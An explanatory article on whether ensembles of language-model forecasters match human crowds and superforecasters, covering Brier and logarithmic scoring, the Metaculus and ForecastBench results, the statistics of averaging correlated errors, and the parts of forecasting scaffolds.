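# When ensembles of language model forecasters match or beat human crowds

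## What is being compared, and how are forecasts scored?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of a future event when asked. For example, a model might give a 30% chance that a central bank cuts interest rates in March. An ensemble averages several of these estimates, from repeated runs of one model or from different models, much as a crowd forecast combines the estimates of many people.

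By late 2026 the best AI systems score about as well as the best human groups on two live benchmarks, ForecastBench and the tournament series of Metaculus, a forecasting website. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported several systems that are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a sustained record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. On Metaculus, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put a team of ten hired professionals ahead of the ten best bots (automated forecasters) by 0.26 points per question, a margin too small to distinguish from luck. The blogger Scott Alexander reads these results as AI equalling or beating top humans on traditional forecasting questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026), while Metaculus warned that its own near-level result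 of spring 2026 "should not be confused with a tie". Much of the disagreement depends on how the scores work, which humans the AI systems are compared with, and how many questions the two sides answered.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability is hard to mark right or wrong, since an event with a 30% chance does sometimes happen. It is easier to judge many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events they put at 30% happen. *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024), a report on the first Metaculus tournament between bots and professionals, found the bots poorly calibrated. Events they put at 29% happened only 12% of the time. The professionals were better calibrated, but not perfectly. In the top fifth of their forecasts, the median was 83%, and 72% of those events happened.

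A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which events are more likely to happen. In the second quarter of 2025, about 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus bot tournament resolved No, so a forecaster who answered 20% to every one would have had near-perfect calibration. That forecaster would lack discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Liptay measured discrimination as the difference between the average forecast on questions that resolved Yes and the average on those that resolved No. The difference was 36 percentage points for the professionals and 21 for the bots. A simple correction, such as lowering every 30% forecast to 20%, can fix poor calibration, but it can't add knowledge about which events will happen.

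The Brier score rewards both qualities. For one question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.49. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all questions, and lower is better.

Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the true chance is 70%. A forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, whereas saying 0.9 or 0.5 gives a worse expected score of 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a plausible rule that lacks it, in which the score is the probability assigned to the actual outcome and higher scores are better. On whether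 a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who believes the true 17% scores 0.72 on average by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%.

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and perfect foresight gives 0. The 0.25 baseline can be easy to beat. If 80% of the questions in a set resolve No, a forecaster who always answers 20% scores 0.16 without knowing anything about the individual questions. Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable. This is a practical problem for *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which regularly renews its questions, because a model released in 2026 is never tested on the questions that human forecasters answered in 2024. Half of the benchmark's questions now come from prediction platforms ("market questions") and half from templates filled with data series such as stock prices or riot counts ("dataset questions").

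The benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) explains that the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on that question. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill together. At the time, superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. GPT-4.5's score was 25% worse, though both were well below the 0.25 baseline, superforecasters by 68% and GPT-4.5 by 60%.

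To make such numbers easier to read, the Forecasting Research Institute in March 2026 adopted the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

On this index, 100 is perfect foresight, and always answering 50% scores 50. Applying the formula directly to the October 2025 scores converts 0.081 to 71.5 and 0.101 to 68.2. A forecaster who gave 71.5% to every event that happened and 28.5% to every event that didn't would have an index of 71.5. The index is not the percentage of answers that were right, since a forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the correct side every time and have an index of 51.

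The index has two weaknesses. The first is that, because it takes a square root, honest reporting is not always the best strategy. Kučinskas and colleagues originally called the index strictly proper but withdrew the claim after readers objected. The distortion shrinks as questions accumulate, and with ten independent questions the best strategy is already very close to honest reporting. The second weakness, which matters more to anyone who quotes the leaderboard, is that index values are comparable only if they come from the same day's table. Before taking the root, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of the question pool back to the adjusted score, and the pool changes. Dominus (2026) traced the effect in *The Copier Line*, a forum post that recomputes the benchmark's market scores. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although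 their forecasts dated from July 2024 and had not changed.

### Logarithmic scores and what −20 means

Metaculus uses a different strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, a probability of 50% scores −0.69, and certainty in the wrong answer scores minus infinity. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, so a single one can ruin a forecaster's average log score while their average Brier score stays respectable. For an event that doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 99% to 99.9% worsens the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, but lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9.

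The Peer score, one of two relative scores built on the log score, is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. Peer scores sum to zero across the participants, so a forecaster's score depends on who else takes part. The median forecast of the whole Metaculus community averages 12.9 on the main site. GreeneiBot2, the bot that won the spring 2026 tournament, averaged 18.9, but against other bots, so the two averages don't show which is the better forecaster.

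When only two forecasters take part, the Peer score becomes the head-to-head score. Metaculus defined it that way in its 2024 methodology, and the formula in the *Scores FAQ* then reduces to the one that Liptay gives:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are those given to the actual outcome. If the bots say 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots score −22 when the event happens and +47 when it doesn't. On numeric questions the height of each side's probability curve at the true value takes the place of the probability.

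In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20.03, according to Metaculus. Since e^(−0.2003) is about 0.82, on geometric average the bots gave the actual outcomes 82% as much probability as the professionals did, or about 41% where the professionals gave 50%. The summer 2026 score of −0.26 corresponds to 99.7%, or 49.9% where the professionals gave 50%.

Liptay offers another translation. Suppose every question is a fair coin flip and a perfect forecaster always says 50%. A rival who randomly says 28% or 72% will average −11.3, the bots' score in the third quarter of 2024. By the same calculation, an average of −20 corresponds to randomly saying 21% or 79%, and −0.26 to randomly saying 46% or 54%. These errors are larger than the first translation suggests because a random error improves the score on about half the questions, and those gains offset most of the losses.

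### The human yardsticks

"Human-level" can refer to at least five different standards. The weakest is the median forecast of members of the public, whose forecasts ForecastBench collected alongside those of superforecasters. This public median ranked second on the leaderboard in 2024 but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025 as language models passed it.

The Metaculus community is harder to beat. Its members choose to forecast, many of them for years, and the site publishes a median of their forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. That median has ranked among the top ten forecasters on the site in every two-year period since 2016.

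A market price is the probability implied by trading on a platform such as Polymarket, where people bet money on outcomes. Its accuracy depends on the date. Across 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, Dominus computed a Brier score of 0.084 for the price on the day the organisers built the question set and 0.077 for the price ten days later, when forecasts were due. Forecasters see the older price, but the benchmark scores them against the newer one.

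The professionals, whom Metaculus calls Pros, are ten people hired for their long, accurate records and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They work more like a team than a crowd. In the 2025 tournament, they had two days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. Bots could not see the Pros' forecasts or comments. The group may also be getting better, since its members have practised together over several tournaments and have AI tools to speed up their research. The Pros whom Metaculus asked credited the teamwork more than the tools.

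ForecastBench's superforecaster median comes from 39 people who forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and could see the market price. On the 57 market questions from that round with known outcomes, their Brier score was 0.083, better than the market's 0.100, so this is a demanding standard. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has objected that it is unfair to compare two-year-old forecasts with machines that keep improving. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the age of the forecasts among its caveats and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Pros and superforecasters have answered different questions on different platforms, so their published scores do not show which group is better.

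All five yardsticks combine the views of many people. Combining usually helps, and the *Scores FAQ* describes the community median as less noisy and less biased than most of the individual forecasters in it. When one model is compared with a human median, only the human side benefits from averaging, so the result reflects that benefit as well as the forecasters' skill. In 2024 the Pro median beat all 34 bots that had answered more than half the shared questions, partly through skill and partly because it was a median of ten forecasts.

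Metaculus deals with this by comparing the median of a team of bots with the median of a team of Pros. In spring 2026 the bots roughly matched the Pros as teams but not as individuals. The team of ten bots finished 1.25 points behind the Pro team, and the best single bot finished 4.51 points behind it. When all entrants competed as individuals, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. The gap between the teams was probably smaller because the Pros had already pooled much of what they knew by reading one another's comments, which left less for a median to add. Comparing an ensemble of models with a single human expert would favor the models.

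### Backtests and live tests

A backtest asks a model questions whose answers are already known. It is cheap, and a researcher can run thousands of questions in an afternoon. But the answers may be in the model's training data (contamination), or the model may find them during the test, for example in a news article that a search engine has misdated (leakage). A live test avoids both problems because the forecasts are recorded before the outcomes exist. Metaculus' May synthesis, *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), attributed most claims that bots equal the best humans to backtests that nobody had reliably reproduced in large live tests. The close live results on Metaculus and ForecastBench therefore carry more weight than backtests.

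Live tests also have drawbacks, starting with the wait for results. ForecastBench keeps a new system off its main leaderboard for 50 days, and early scores depend mostly on the questions that resolve soonest. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, Good Judgment complained that the resolved questions leaned towards short horizons and questions based on datasets.

Scoring questions that resolve early can also bias the results. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions of the form "Will X happen within ten years?", each with a true chance of 20%. After one year, about two events will have happened, and no question can have resolved No yet. At that point, a forecaster who wrongly said 50% on every question scores better than one who correctly said 20%. Metaculus therefore left each question out of its analysis until its scheduled closing date.

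A bot in a live test can also copy the community median or a market price, and it will score well without doing any forecasting. To limit this, Metaculus hides the Pros' answers and favours questions that other sites don't carry. ForecastBench instead gives the market price to entrants on its tournament leaderboard.

### What "not statistically distinguishable" means

Average scores are uncertain because a different set of questions would have produced different averages. Analysts describe the uncertainty in the gap between the two sides' averages with a 95% confidence interval (a range of true gaps that fit the data) or a p-value (the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two sides were equally good). A result is "not statistically distinguishable" from parity when the interval includes zero, but the interval may also include large gaps.

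In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bot team scored −8.9 with an interval from −18.8 to 1.0, which is not a significant difference. The bots had almost certainly not caught up, and the test was too small to show the gap. They had clearly lost the quarter before, and they clearly lost the next two, scoring −17.7 and −20.03.

Small samples have also been a problem in academic comparisons. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) criticizes a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, which found that a crowd of language models rivalled a human crowd, for using only 30 questions.

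The recent Metaculus results are closer, but their intervals are still wide. In spring 2026, the score was −1.25 over 99 questions, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The lower end is a meaningful handicap, equivalent to randomly forecasting 35% or 65% on coin flips instead of 50%, while the upper end would put the bots ahead. If scores continued to vary as much between questions as they did that season, it would take roughly 800 questions for the interval around a true gap of 1.25 points to exclude zero.

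The summer figure of −0.26 is less precise than the spring one, since its p-value of 0.935 implies an interval of about −6.5 to +6. Wilson found that the apparent further progress from spring to summer was well within chance.

The effective number of questions is often smaller than the count because some questions are related. Metaculus once asked whether mpox, a viral disease, would reach each of 15 countries. If it spread, many answers would be Yes together, so the 15 questions carried much less information than 15 unrelated ones. Metaculus therefore introduced weights that count each question in a group of N logically related ones as log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1) of a question, so three such questions together count as one and a half.

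Testing many entrants creates the opposite danger, of finding a difference that isn't there. If you toss each of 100 fair coins five times, about three will come up heads every time. Similarly, in a tournament with hundreds of bots, a few will beat the Pros by luck. Metaculus therefore picks its bot team using questions the Pros did not answer, then compares that team with the Pros once, on the questions the Pros did answer.

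Failing to find a difference between two sides does not show that they are equal. To show that, the analyst has to choose a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, preferably in advance, and then show that the whole interval lies inside it. With a margin of 5 points either way, the spring 2026 result would just pass and the summer result would fail, even though the summer average is closer to zero. Choosing the margin is a practical judgement, because a gap that is harmless in a box-office forecast may be serious in a pandemic forecast.

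## Why does averaging forecasts help, and how much does it help language models?

When several forecasters estimate the same probability, some come out too high and some too low, and averaging lets part of those errors cancel. Averaging is mathematically guaranteed to have some benefit for any group, whether its members are people or language models. The benefit is smaller when the members make similar mistakes, as language models tend to do.

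### What the arithmetic guarantees

Suppose several forecasters each give a probability f for the same event, and let f̄ be the mean of those probabilities. Each forecaster's error has two parts, the distance from the group mean and the group mean's distance from the outcome:

f − o = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − o).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Averaged over the group, the product term vanishes, because distances from a mean always sum to zero. Moving one of the remaining terms across gives

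(f̄ − o)² = average of (f − o)² − average of (f − f̄)².

The Brier score of the mean forecast equals the average of the members' Brier scores minus the variance of their forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean forecast).

For example, suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.1167. The variance of the forecasts is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.0267. The mean forecast is 0.7, and its Brier score is 0.09, which is 0.1167 − 0.0267. If the event doesn't happen, the forecasters' scores average 0.5167 and the mean forecast scores 0.49, so averaging the forecasts again improves the score by 0.0267.

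Since a variance can't be negative, the mean forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, and it scores better whenever two of them disagree. The same is true of the logarithmic score, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. But the mean can score worse than the best member. In the example, the forecaster who said 0.9 scored 0.01, far better than the group's 0.09. Anyone who had known in advance to trust that forecaster would have done better to ignore the other two. It is therefore unsurprising when an ensemble beats its average member, and more interesting when it beats the member that looked best beforehand.

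The identity is also known as the Diversity Prediction Theorem, a name from the social scientist Scott Page. Douven (2026) warns in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that more disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy, because the three quantities can't vary independently. If the forecasts in the example spread out to 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the variance more than doubles to 0.06, but the members' average score worsens by the same amount, to 0.15, and the mean still scores 0.09. Adding a fourth forecaster who says 0.1 to the original three raises the variance to 0.0875, but it lowers the mean to 0.55 and worsens its score from 0.09 to 0.20. Douven also cites forecasting data from the physicists Reia and Fontanari in which groups with a wider spread of estimates had larger collective errors.

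### Why shared errors survive averaging

How much error averaging removes depends on whether the members' errors are in the same direction. If p is the true chance of the event, a forecast f has an error of f − p and an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term reflects chance, and no forecaster can reduce it, but averaging can reduce the second.

Suppose that each forecaster's error is zero on average and has variance σ², and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one forecaster's error gives no hint of another's, and a correlation of 1 means that their errors always match. The variance of the average of n forecasts adds up n individual variances and n(n − 1) shared terms of size ρσ², all divided by n², which simplifies to

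σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. With 12 forecasters and ρ = 0.8, the expression in brackets equals 0.817, so averaging removes only 18% of the error variance, as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters would. With ρ = 0.3, it equals 0.358, so averaging removes 64%, as much as about 2.8 independent forecasters would.

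The effect on the Brier score is even smaller, because most of the score comes from chance. In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, and one who is off by 20 percentage points can expect 0.25. Averaging the forecasts of 12 forecasters who are each off by that much gives an expected score of 0.243 when ρ is 0.8 and 0.224 when ρ is 0.3.

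The formula also shows that the first few forecasters provide most of the gain. Whatever the correlation, two forecasters achieve half of the reduction that an unlimited number would, four achieve three quarters and ten achieve 90%.

All this assumes that the errors are zero on average. If every member leans towards "yes" by 10 points, the group's average does too, whatever the size of the group.

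Language models tend to make the same errors for several reasons. They learn from much the same public text, so a gap or mistake in that text affects many of them. Their developers train them in similar ways. Models that can search the web find the same news stories and market prices. Repeated runs of a single model have even more in common because they differ only in the random choice of words, and averaging them mostly removes that randomness. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, a study of football forecasts, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason. They argue that no developer trained these models specifically to predict unplayed matches, so their forecasting ability is a by-product of general training, and similar training gives similar by-products. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

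Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok for win, draw and loss probabilities about a day before each of the 104 matches of the men's football World Cup. The four models, which could all search the web, gave the highest probability to the same result in 92% of matches.

These four models were often wrong together. Their agreement alone doesn't prove this, because perfect forecasters would also agree. But Ding and colleagues discuss eight matches that all four got wrong, and their accuracy figures imply many more. GPT-5.5 picked the wrong result in 33 matches, and the four models' picks differed in only eight, so all four made the same wrong pick in at least 25.

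The likely reason is that the models' probabilities closely followed the betting market. The correlation between each model's probability for the first-named team and the market's was between 0.97 and 0.99, even though the models justified their forecasts very differently. Claude cited the betting odds in every explanation, while Gemini cited them in 12% and wrote almost entirely about the football. Models that give different reasons can therefore still make similar errors. The rare disagreements also added little information. One model dissented from the other three in eight matches, and the market had each of those matches close to even.

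### Rules for combining forecasts

The simplest rule is the mean. The median is the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of forecasts is even. The log-odds mean converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so 70% becomes 2.33. It then averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. Extremizing pushes a combined forecast further from 50%, for instance by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. The table shows the result of each rule for the three forecasts used above, and for the same forecasts with the highest one raised to 99%.

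| Rule | 50%, 70%, 90% | 50%, 70%, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70% | 73% |
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| Log-odds mean | 73% | 86% |
| Mean, extremized by a factor of 2 | 84% | 88% |

The median ignores how far out an extreme forecast lies, so a single wild answer has little effect on it. But unlike the mean, it can score worse than its members' average score. If three forecasters say 20%, 20% and 80% and the event happens, the median scores 0.64, worse than the members' average of 0.44, while the mean scores 0.36. The log-odds mean reacts strongly to near-certainty, as the last column shows. This helps if a forecaster who says 99% has good grounds for it, but hurts if the forecaster is merely overconfident.

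The case for extremizing, like the case for averaging, depends on how much the forecasters have in common. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone with both pieces should multiply the odds (2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44) and forecast 84%. The mean forecast, 70%, is too cautious because it counts the evidence only once. But if both forecasters read the same article, there is only one piece of evidence, and 70% is right. Models that share training data and search results are closer to this second situation.

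The evidence on extremizing is mixed. In the football forecasts of Ding and colleagues, all four models were underconfident. The result they rated most likely happened more often than they had estimated, so extremizing would have helped. But favourites won more often in that tournament than the betting odds implied, so this may not hold elsewhere. Douven's models were overconfident. Developers of forecasting bots also disagree about extremizing, according to a Metaculus survey of those who entered its spring 2026 tournament.

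All these rules treat the forecasters equally. A learned rule instead uses past questions with known outcomes to set each forecaster's weight. The simplest is logistic regression, which multiplies each forecast by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A weight can be negative, so that a higher forecast from that member lowers the combined forecast. A neural network can learn more complicated combinations, such as giving one model weight only when another model's forecast is similar. Learned rules need many resolved questions, and the weights may no longer suit the ensemble after a developer replaces one of its models.

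### How much language models have gained

The best-known comparison between a language model ensemble and a human crowd is now mainly of historical interest. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) used 31 live yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and had 925 participants. They asked 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, each question three times within two days of its opening. The ensemble forecast was the median of all the answers. The human forecast was the median on the tournament's page at the end of the same day, or of the second day for questions that had just opened.

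The ensemble had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.85). The ensemble also scored significantly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, which GPT-4 alone had failed to do in an earlier study by Schoenegger and Park.

The comparison with people had little statistical power. Based on the reported variation in scores, the 95% interval for the gap between the two crowds runs from about −0.07 to +0.09. Its upper end is nearly twice the 0.05 by which the ensemble beat a constant 50%. The two crowds also passed a test for equality, but Schoenegger and colleagues had not registered its margin of 0.081 in advance, and they acknowledge that it is wide. With that margin, an ensemble with a true score of 0.27, worse than always answering 50%, could have counted as equal to the human crowd.

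The 12 models' scores average 0.23, so the ensemble improved on its average member by about 0.03. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than both crowds. This is weak evidence against averaging, because the best of 12 models on 31 questions owes part of its lead to luck, and GPT-4's poor result in the earlier study gave no reason to pick it beforehand. The only significant differences between models involved Cohere's Coral, which scored 0.38.

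The study also found that the models shared a bias, which averaging can't remove. Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events, or 45%, happened. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this bias towards "yes" to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. A constant bias of 12 points adds about 0.015 to a Brier score, more than the measured gap between the ensemble and the human crowd.

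Douven's study covers more questions and newer models, and tests whether any rule for combining forecasts works better than the median. It used 15 models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money. The models answered without web search. The main comparison covers 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. Douven fitted the learned rules on 160 older questions, and some of their outcomes may have been in the models' training data.

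On the 94 questions, the mean of the models' forecasts scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, and the log-odds mean did worse than both. The learned rules did better, with a neural network scoring 0.264 and logistic regression 0.241. Douven concludes that ensembles of language models can show a wisdom-of-crowds effect if the rule for combining them accounts for how their errors are related.

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, beating all 15 models, their mean, their median and the neural network. The neural network scored 0.264, and every individual model did worse. Only logistic regression beat the 0.25 baseline, by 0.009. It beat the mean by 0.072, but always answering 50% would have beaten the mean by 0.063. The models were badly overconfident about events on which they had no current information, so rules that kept closer to 50% were penalized less. That probably also explains why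 the mean beat the median and the log-odds mean.

The learned rules did extract some information. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the models' mean assigned the higher probability to the one that happened 50% of the time, no better than chance. Logistic regression did so 63% of the time. But it forecast better than the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them.

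Douven attributes the advantage to diversity, meaning that a model's errors are only weakly correlated with those of the other models. Models with more independent errors tended to receive larger weights (a rank correlation of 0.48), while a model's individual accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its weight (−0.08). Nine of the 15 weights were negative. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of conventional significance, and regression often produces weights of mixed sign when its inputs are strongly correlated and there are few examples.

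Douven also had a program search for simple formulas that mimic the neural network. One of the simplest subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a probability. This formula scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, almost as well as logistic regression with all 15 models. Douven takes this as a sign that most of the benefit comes from a few complementary patterns of error. However, the formula can only produce values between 27% and 73%, so its score would be close to 0.25 simply because its forecasts stay near 50%.

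Models that can search the web make better forecasts, but combining them may help even less. Wang and colleagues had six of them predict the 2026 World Cup matches: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi, GLM and Seed. Each model received the same files on the two teams and could search the web before kickoff. Their picks for win, draw or loss were right 63.9% of the time on average. A majority vote was right in 68 of 104 matches (65.4%), compared with 69 (66.3%) for Claude, the best single model, and 67 (64.4%) for always picking the bookmaker's favourite.

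The vote could make little difference because all six models picked the same result in 76% of matches. In the remaining 25 or so, it could only choose among the models' picks. It could not correct their shared tendency to predict too few draws. Each model predicted between 8 and 14, but 27 matches were level after 90 minutes. On other bets, the vote sometimes did worse than the average model. It was right 52.9% of the time on whether a match would have more than two goals, compared with 56.9% for the average model.

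This is a hard test for averaging because a vote on picks discards the probabilities, so the guarantee for the mean forecast doesn't apply. World Cup football also has an active betting market, which gives every model the same good estimate. Models may have more separate information to pool on questions without a public price.

### How many forecasters to combine

The Metaculus tournaments are a more useful test because they cover many subjects and rank bots on separate qualifying questions, so someone could have picked the top-ranked bot from past results. In spring 2026, that bot finished 4.51 points behind the professionals, while teams of the two to ten highest-ranked bots all finished about 2 points behind. The teams therefore beat their strongest member, which averaging does not guarantee. A team of four scored highest, but the differences among the small teams were too noisy to identify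 a best size.

The correlation formula predicts this early levelling-off when forecasters are equally good, but it can't explain the decline that followed as Metaculus added lower-ranked bots. The team's score began to fall at about ten members and levelled off at about 50, clearly worse than the small teams' scores. The decline was larger in summer 2026, when, according to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, against −0.26 for the top ten. On geometric average, the full team gave the actual outcomes about 89% as much probability as the professionals did.

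Adding a weaker forecaster to an average can help or hurt its accuracy. If you average a strong forecaster with a weaker one whose errors are r times as large, and their errors have correlation ρ, the average beats the strong forecaster alone only if r² + 2ρr is less than 3. With a correlation of 0.3, the weaker forecaster's errors can be up to 46% larger and the average will still be better. With a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 11%. Because language models' errors are highly correlated, a new model has to be nearly as good as the existing ones to be worth including.

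Many bots on the full teams were weaker and similar to one another. In spring, Metaculus ran 65 of the 173 bots. Those 65 all used the same prompt, and most differed only in the underlying model. Some of the models were well over a year old. Taking the median protects a team against a few wild forecasts but not against a majority of mediocre ones.

Metaculus suggests that future tests should look for strong bots that complement one another, since a bot that is very good at one type of question may rank too low overall to make a team chosen by total score. Some developers already combine models that complement one another. Nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source entry in spring 2026, takes the median of several leading models' forecasts and includes Grok because its forecasts correlate less with the others. It finished 11th of 173, but a single ranking isn't enough to separate the effect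 of including Grok from that of the rest of the bot's design.

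## What do forecasting systems add to a bare language model?

The bots in these tournaments consist of a language model and a scaffold, the program that searches for news, asks the model for forecasts, and combines and corrects the answers. Without a scaffold, a model has no information about events after its training data ended, and its forecast for the same question changes from one run to the next. Some scaffolds run only one search and use a 30-line prompt. Others coordinate ten or more agents, which are copies of a model that decide what to look up next.

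### One question, step by step

The forecasting company Mantic uses the example "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?" in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). Few systems take every step described here, but each step is in use.

The system first gathers information. Before searching, it may ask a model to split the question into smaller ones, such as whether US forces are moving towards the Caribbean and how often similar build-ups have led to strikes. Mantic's agents look for reports of military movements, statements by President Trump and news about the Venezuelan economy. In older designs, the program runs a fixed set of searches once and pastes the results into the prompt. In agentic search, the model reads the first results before it chooses the next query, so a report about a warship can lead it to look up earlier deployments. The system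 then discards irrelevant and outdated articles.

Next, the model forecasts several times, often with separate research for each run. It may state a probability directly, but Mantic's model describes several scenarios, gives each a probability distribution for the date of an attack, and weights them. The weighted mixture gives the chance of an attack before the deadline.

Some systems average the forecasts from several runs and have another model, the supervisor, read their explanations and look for disagreements. If some runs assumed that an aircraft carrier had left the region and others that it had stayed, the supervisor can search for the answer and revise the forecast.

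Platt scaling then corrects forecasts that are generally too cautious or too bold. It multiplies each forecast's log-odds by one number, as extremizing does, and adds another. Both numbers are usually fitted on past questions. With a multiplier of 1.73 and nothing added, 30% becomes 19%, 60% becomes 67% and 85% becomes 95%.

Finally, a cap limits how extreme a forecast can be. Suppose a bot arrives at 99% and its developer has set a cap of 95%. On Metaculus' logarithmic scale, the cap lowers the score by about 4 points if the event happens (100 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.95)) and raises it by about 161 points if it doesn't (100 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01)). The cap therefore improves the bot's average score on its 99% forecasts if more than about one in 40 of them are wrong. Bots can make such mistakes by, for instance, treating an open question as already resolved.

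### Testing the parts of the AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater that uses OpenAI's o3 with ten independent agents, a supervisor and Platt scaling. The system clearly beat o3 without these additions, with Brier scores of 0.1076 against 0.1221 on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, and 0.1099 against 0.1262 on a later snapshot of the benchmark with 602 questions. It also scored slightly better than the superforecaster median, which was 0.1110 on the first set (p = 0.15) and 0.1152 on the second (p = 0.09). Neither of these differences is significant, and the two results are not independent, because the superforecasters forecast only once.

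Platt scaling could have given the system of Alur and colleagues an unfair advantage, since nobody had corrected the human forecasts. They therefore also applied it to the superforecaster median, using the multiplier that worked best for it, and their system still performed better.

They also tested the parts of the system separately on the 498 questions:

| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after |
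|---|---|---|
| Agentic search instead of no search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten runs instead of one run | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor with search instead of a simple average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Platt scaling of the forecasts | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

All of these are backtests, in which search results can reveal outcomes, so the gain from search is the most doubtful figure.

The gain also depended on how the system searched. A fixed set of three queries to the weaker of two search services scored 0.1217, hardly better than no search. Alur and colleagues suggest that poor searching explains why Karger and colleagues and Schoenegger and colleagues found no benefit from search. They also suggest that models in earlier studies needed news less because their prompts included market prices, but their own results barely support this. On 76 questions from prediction platforms, agentic search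 improved the score by 0.031 when the system could not see the price and by 0.028 when it could.

Averaging runs helped, as expected from the arithmetic of ensembles, and most of the gain came from the first five runs. Using the mean, trimmed mean or median made a difference of at most 0.0004.

The evidence for the supervisor is weaker. When a model read the ten forecasts and wrote its own, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. The successful version searches for facts that would settle the disagreements, rates its confidence in the new forecast, and replaces the average only if that confidence is high. This improved the score by 0.0015, but the paper's two estimates for a single run, 0.1182 and 0.1199, differ by more than that. On a harder set of questions, the system scored worse with the supervisor (0.1258) than without it (0.1242).

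Platt scaling, used here to move forecasts away from 50%, gave a larger gain. Alur and colleagues argue that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, probably because of the human feedback in their training. If a model says 60% when the true chance is 85%, raising the forecast to 67% improves its expected Brier score from 0.190 to 0.160. If 60% was right, the same change worsens the score by only 0.005. But the correction pushes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth, and a correction fitted on one set of questions may work less well on others. Alur and colleagues took their multiplier, √3, from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden. Fitting the correction on an older question set instead gave a score of 0.1104.

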